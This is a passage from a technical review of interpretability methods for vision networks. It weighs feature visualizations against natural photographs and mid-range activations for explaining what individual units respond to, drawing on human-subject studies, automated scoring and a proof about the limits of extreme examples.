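where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values for that category, and τ sets the width. Suppressing only the values in this range damaged the other categories less than switching off the whole neuron, by up to 25 percentage points. This supports reading a neuron by range, but part of the benefit may come simply from changing fewer values. A control that suppressed a random range containing equally many values would show how much. The experiments also used datasets with between 2 and 14 categories. Ranges that hardly overlap among four kinds of news may overlap a great deal once the neuron sees everything else people write.

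### Why the middle is hard to read

Images from the middle of the range are often difficult to label. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which describes a method for naming units automatically, tests its labels on random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels fit the top 0.1% well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed concepts only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple concepts fit these images better than labels for complex concepts did.

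This is partly because individual classes are rare. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so even if a unit detected one class perfectly, at least 90% of its top 1% of images would show other things. Colours are common enough to fill the top 5%. The method's developers give the same explanation. A change of subject between percentiles therefore doesn't by itself show that a unit is polysemantic.

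The other likely reason is interference from superposition. Suppose a unit represents a feature that is present in one image in a thousand and raises the unit's value by about 10. Every image also has 100 other active features whose directions overlap with the unit's, and each adds or subtracts 0.1 at random, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of 1. About 23 in 24 of the images with values above 2 then don't contain the feature, while nearly all of the images above 5 do contain it. As a result, the middle images can look unrelated to each other and to the top images, even though the unit represents only one feature.

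Interference of this kind should produce images with no common theme. The medium activations of the "Ghana" neuron had a clear theme, so such interference is a poor explanation for them. If a theme appears in the middle range, a researcher should check its base rate and then take it seriously.

Images from the middle of a unit's activation range sometimes reveal an association that the top images don't. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to classify white shapes as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, position indicated the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest score for "square" were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. Among six random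 images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere.

This makes sense because a score near zero often means that the evidence conflicts, as in a tense image. A heart on the left, for example, has the wrong shape but the right position. At the top of the range, shape and size dominate the score, and the effect of position is too small to see. But six images is a small sample. If a third of all shapes are on the left, at least four out of six would be there by chance about 10% of the time. The network's internal representations also showed some grouping by position, which gives this interpretation some support.

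O'Mahony and colleagues also found that images with middling scores for a class included mislabelled photographs and exceptions to misleading patterns in the training data. They used such images to retrain classifiers that relied on those patterns. These were output units, whose scores have a known meaning. Conflicting evidence is harder to recognize in a hidden unit because nobody knows in advance which category the evidence is about.

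### Frequency and effect

Common images are worth examining only if the unit affects the network's output on them. To measure this effect, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each ImageNet validation image. They then calculated what share of a channel's total effect came from its most activating images.

If a unit's effect on an image is proportional to its activation, the exponential example predicts that the top fraction q of the images accounts for q × (1 − ln q) of the total effect. Their results are close to this prediction.

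| Images with the highest activations | Measured share of the effect | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% | 33% |
| 50% | 77% | 85% |

A typical image in the top 100 has nearly eight times the effect of an average image, but there are so few of them that they account for very little of the total. The close match comes partly from averaging over layers. In the first convolution, the top tenth of the images accounts for only 12% of the effect, so the unit matters almost equally on all images. In the last stage, the top tenth accounts for 39%.

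Masking experiments by La Rosa and colleagues also suggest that activations across the whole range affect predictions. Setting the values in the lowest of their five clusters to zero changed 9.7% of predictions, and zeroing each of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. But masking only the highest 0.5% of values changed 12.9%, about as many as masking an entire middle cluster.

A channel can affect the output without being useful. Oikarinen and Weng add up the sizes of the changes regardless of whether the channel helped or hurt, so interference counts as much as correct detection. A value of 2 has the same influence on later units whether it comes from a faint feature or from interference among a hundred overlapping ones. Their measurement also misses inhibition entirely, because when a ReLU has already set a negative value to zero, setting it to zero again changes nothing.

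Choosing each image with a probability proportional to its activation is a compromise between sampling all images equally and taking only the most extreme ones. Gorton selected training data for the sparse autoencoders this way to avoid using most of the computation on nearly empty backgrounds. A sample chosen this way for labelling would represent images roughly in proportion to their effect. In the exponential example, half of the sample would lie above 1.7, but fewer than one image in a hundred would lie above 7. A researcher would still have to add the strongest images separately, and would have to repeat the procedure for the negative side using the size of the negative pre-activation.

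## How well extreme images predict responses to ordinary images

If extreme images explain a unit, people who study them should be able to predict the unit's response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on channels of InceptionV1. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that give it very low values, along with two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range. The participant chose the photograph that activates the channel more.

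The first experiment tested ten people familiar with convolutional networks on 45 channels. With synthetic reference images, they chose correctly 82% of the time. With photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline for judging the synthetic images. They had picked nine of the channels because these looked easy to interpret, but participants did not do significantly better on them than on the 36 random ones.

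The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 channels. Thirteen of the participants had no experience with such networks but did about as well as the experts.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine from each end | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine from each end | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one from the positive end | 64% | 73% |

Showing participants more reference images helped, and so did adding the least activating images to the most activating ones. Three participants said the least activating images had been important to their decisions, and a few worked by elimination, looking for the photograph that belonged with those images. So the low end often has some content that people can recognize from examples, even though Hamblin and colleagues' participants had trouble guessing it from the positive end of late directions.

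Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by pre-activation, averaged over all positions. This avoids ties at zero, so their low photographs really are the lowest in the set.

### Less extreme photographs

The task is easiest when the choice is between photographs from opposite ends of a unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for less extreme photographs, but left that test to future work. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran it in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, as part of a much larger study with more than 1,900 crowd workers and 767 units from nine models. In the easy version, participants with photographs as references were right about 80% of the time for every model. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs in every model tested with them, and none of the newer models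 was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

For two of the models, a ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50, they then kept the same extreme references but asked about less extreme photographs. With synthetic references, accuracy fell close to chance when these photographs came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. With photographs as references, accuracy also dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and it fell further at the 95th.

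The photographs in the easy version ranked just below the top 180. With 1.2 million images, that rank corresponds to an activation of about 8.7 in the idealized exponential unit from the previous section. The unit's 99th percentile is 4.6, its 95th is 3.0, and its median is 0.69. So the synthetic images stopped being useful at an activation still far above that of a typical photograph.

Some of the errors may come from the units rather than the images, because a unit that detects something rare has mostly unrelated photographs near its 99th percentile. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue that the harder photographs should show the same behaviour as the easy ones, because each unit's activations form one smooth peak rather than several. But a rare feature that varies in strength can also produce a smooth tail. A better check would be to give people references from the 99th percentile too.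 If they then did well, the extreme references would be the cause of the errors. If they still did badly, the photographs at that level probably have little visible in common.

### An automated version of the task

Experiments with people are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, the image similarity model that Franke and colleagues used for V4 neurons. For a new photograph q, let D(q) be its average similarity to the most activating references minus its average similarity to the least activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice between a high photograph q₊ and a low one q₋ is

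p = σ(α × (D(q₊) − D(q₋)))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs.

The score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two models. New participants found the high-scoring units significantly easier than random units and the low-scoring units significantly harder.

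They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, using photographs as references. InceptionV1 scored highest, and models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. A ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, apparently because its units responded strongly to colour. A high score therefore shows that the images at the two ends look different, which can be true of a unit that detects nothing useful.

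### How the network processes synthetic images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how InceptionV1 processes synthetic images and photographs. They used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so they knew what each should detect. For each of ten random classes, they made ten visualizations and compared them with photographs that the network had classified correctly. If the network recognizes a crocodile the same way in both kinds of image, both should activate similar units in the earlier layers.

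They calculated the rank correlation between the values that two images produce in a layer, and rescaled it:

score = (V − D) / (S − D)

Here V is the average correlation between a visualization and photographs of the same class, S is the average between two photographs of the same class, and D is the average between photographs of different classes. For a visualization of a crocodile, a score of 1 means it is as similar to crocodile photographs as they are to each other, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of a pizza is.

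The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, then rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes visualizations and photographs largely along different paths, which casts doubt on using visualizations to explain responses to photographs.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of image differ in most layers, but weaker evidence about the paths they take through the network. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including many unrelated to crocodiles. A pencil sketch of a crocodile also has different colours and textures from a photograph, so it might score near 0 in the early layers even if the network recognized it with the same snout detectors. The rescaling can also magnify small differences, because S and D may be almost equal in a layer that detects edges, although the researchers left out the few layers where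 the gap was below 0.01. Comparing attributions instead of activations would show whether the same units contribute to the class score for both kinds of image. The experiment also covered only positive visualizations of class units, so it provides no evidence about hidden units or the negative end.

### What two extremes can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well someone could predict a function's value for a new input if they knew only its highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. They proved that no way of interpreting the extreme images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general.

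The proof constructs two functions with the same extremes. Suppose the input x runs from 0 to 1, and consider

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

g(x) = min(1, 2x)

The functions f and g both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, f is 0 and g is 1, so any prediction made from these extremes alone is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Knowing that the function never decreases, or that it is made of straight pieces like a ReLU network, doesn't help, because f and g have both properties.

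Linear filters have the same problem once they have more than one input. For example, one filter on two pixels might have weights 0.9 and −0.1 and a bias of 0.1, and another might have weights 0.1 and −0.9 and a bias of 0.9. If 0 is black and 1 is white, both filters give their maximum of 1 for a white pixel followed by a black one, and their minimum of 0 for the reverse. But for two white pixels, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The extreme images show the sign of each weight but not its size, so they don't reveal which pixel matters more.

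These results concern guarantees, so they don't contradict the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured. Training may rarely produce the functions that would mislead people, although nobody has shown this. The limit also applies to photographs, because an unrestricted function can take any value on images outside a finite set. But if the unit's value changes only gradually from one image to the next, examples from the middle of the range narrow down the possible functions. For f and g, a single example at x = 0.5 distinguishes them.

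Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can alter a network so that its visualizations contain unrelated patterns while its accuracy on photographs barely changes.

### Three faults with different remedies

Feature visualization has three separate weaknesses, and fixing one may not fix the others. The synthetic image can look unlike any photograph, push the unit far beyond its usual values, and leave out some of the things the unit responds to.

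Standard visualizations clearly look unlike photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small six-layer network to tell the two apart, and it was right 99.5% of the time. One remedy is a stronger image prior, which pushes the optimizer toward images that resemble real ones. Diffusion models, such as the one in *DiG-IN*, provide this but may add content of their own. Another option is to change the network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel included a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to its input, which leaves the optimizer fewer noisy patterns to exploit. Synthetic images of its units helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped much more.

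A realistic image can still drive a unit out of its usual range. Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as those of the most activating photographs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model of the brain, where an optimized image activated the simulated face-responsive area about four times as strongly as a portrait did. That comparison used only one portrait, and a search through many photographs might have found one that produced a stronger response.

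At worst, a unit never reaches such extreme values on real images. Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels in a ResNet-50, 0.69% of the total, that stay at zero on the entire ImageNet training set. The visualizations of these channels look as plausible as those of any other channel. InceptionV1 has no such channels.

The obvious remedy is to aim for a moderate value, but the simplest way of doing so failed. Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization once the activation matched that of strongly activating photographs. The resulting images had low colour contrast and hardly any recognizable features. This is probably because very many images produce a moderate activation, and the optimizer stops at one that is still close to its starting noise. A better objective might be to minimize

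(a(x) − t)² + λR(x)

where t is the target value and R(x) penalizes unnatural images. Even after reaching t, the optimizer would then continue to make the image more natural. It would still show only one of many ways to reach that value, and some of these ways may be tense images or interference from other features.

Extreme images, whether synthetic or photographs, can also leave out some of what a unit responds to. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* is meant to address this problem. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel searched for the largest weight on this term at which a unit's synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph. Photographs were still more helpful than the synthetic images, and a lack of variety is probably not the main reason for that difference.

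But diverse examples from the top of the range can't show what a unit responds to at lower levels, such as ethnicity for the "Ghana" neuron. That requires examples from across the range. The drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile is the most relevant result, because it occurred with both photographs and synthetic images. However, these experiments always used references from the extremes, so they don't show how much a sample from the whole range would help.

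### Causes and correlates

The best argument for optimization is that it separates the causes of a response from things that only occur alongside them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that detects feathers. Its most activating photographs will probably also show beaks, claws and blue sky, and more photographs don't help if these things nearly always appear together.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people benefit from this. They took photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants chose which copy they thought activates the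 channel more. For example, someone who knows that feathers cause the response should pick the copy in which the feathers are still visible.

The experiment used 18 channels and 250 crowd workers, 50 for each type of reference. All the references came from the positive end.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
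| None | 60% |

Synthetic reference images raised accuracy by only 7 percentage points compared with no references, and photographs raised it by about the same amount. A simple rule that ignores the channel, such as choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, was right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored at most 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

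Synthetic images gave people no measurable advantage in making causal predictions in this task. But the task is a poor test of whether optimization separates features that usually appear together, such as a bird's feathers and beak. The square covers about a sixth of the photograph, so when it hides the feathers it may well hide the beak too. Painting out only the feathers, or adding feathers to a photograph without a bird, would be a fairer test.

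A synthetic image full of feathers shows that feathers are enough to activate the unit, but not that they are what activates it in photographs. The unit might also respond to beaks, which the optimizer might leave out because feathers fill the space more efficiently.

There is good evidence, even outside artificial networks, that the optimized patterns are sufficient to produce the intended response. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) optimized images on a model of the human visual cortex and showed some of them to people in a brain scanner. The images reliably activated their target regions. The evidence is weaker for suppressing responses, because Gondur and colleagues found that synthesized images suppressed real V4 neurons less than natural images did.

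Photographs can also provide causal information if a researcher adds attribution to them. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers rated how easily they could find a meaning in the images that most activate a concept. Showing which parts of each image contributed to the activation raised the ratings of concepts that had scored low from the images alone, especially in earlier layers. Part of this increase may be regression to the mean, since concepts chosen for their low ratings would tend to be rated higher the second time anyway. The ratings also don't measure whether people can predict a response.

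Synthetic images and photographs sometimes agree. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that, for directions that represent concepts such as cars and horses, optimized images show exaggerated features consistent with the patterns in typical photographs. As of late 2026, photographs are better than synthetic images for predicting which of two very different images excites a unit more, but extreme images of either kind don't predict its response to ordinary images well. Optimized images are most useful for generating hypotheses about what causes a unit's response, which researchers can test by editing photographs and measuring the change in the unit's pre-activation.
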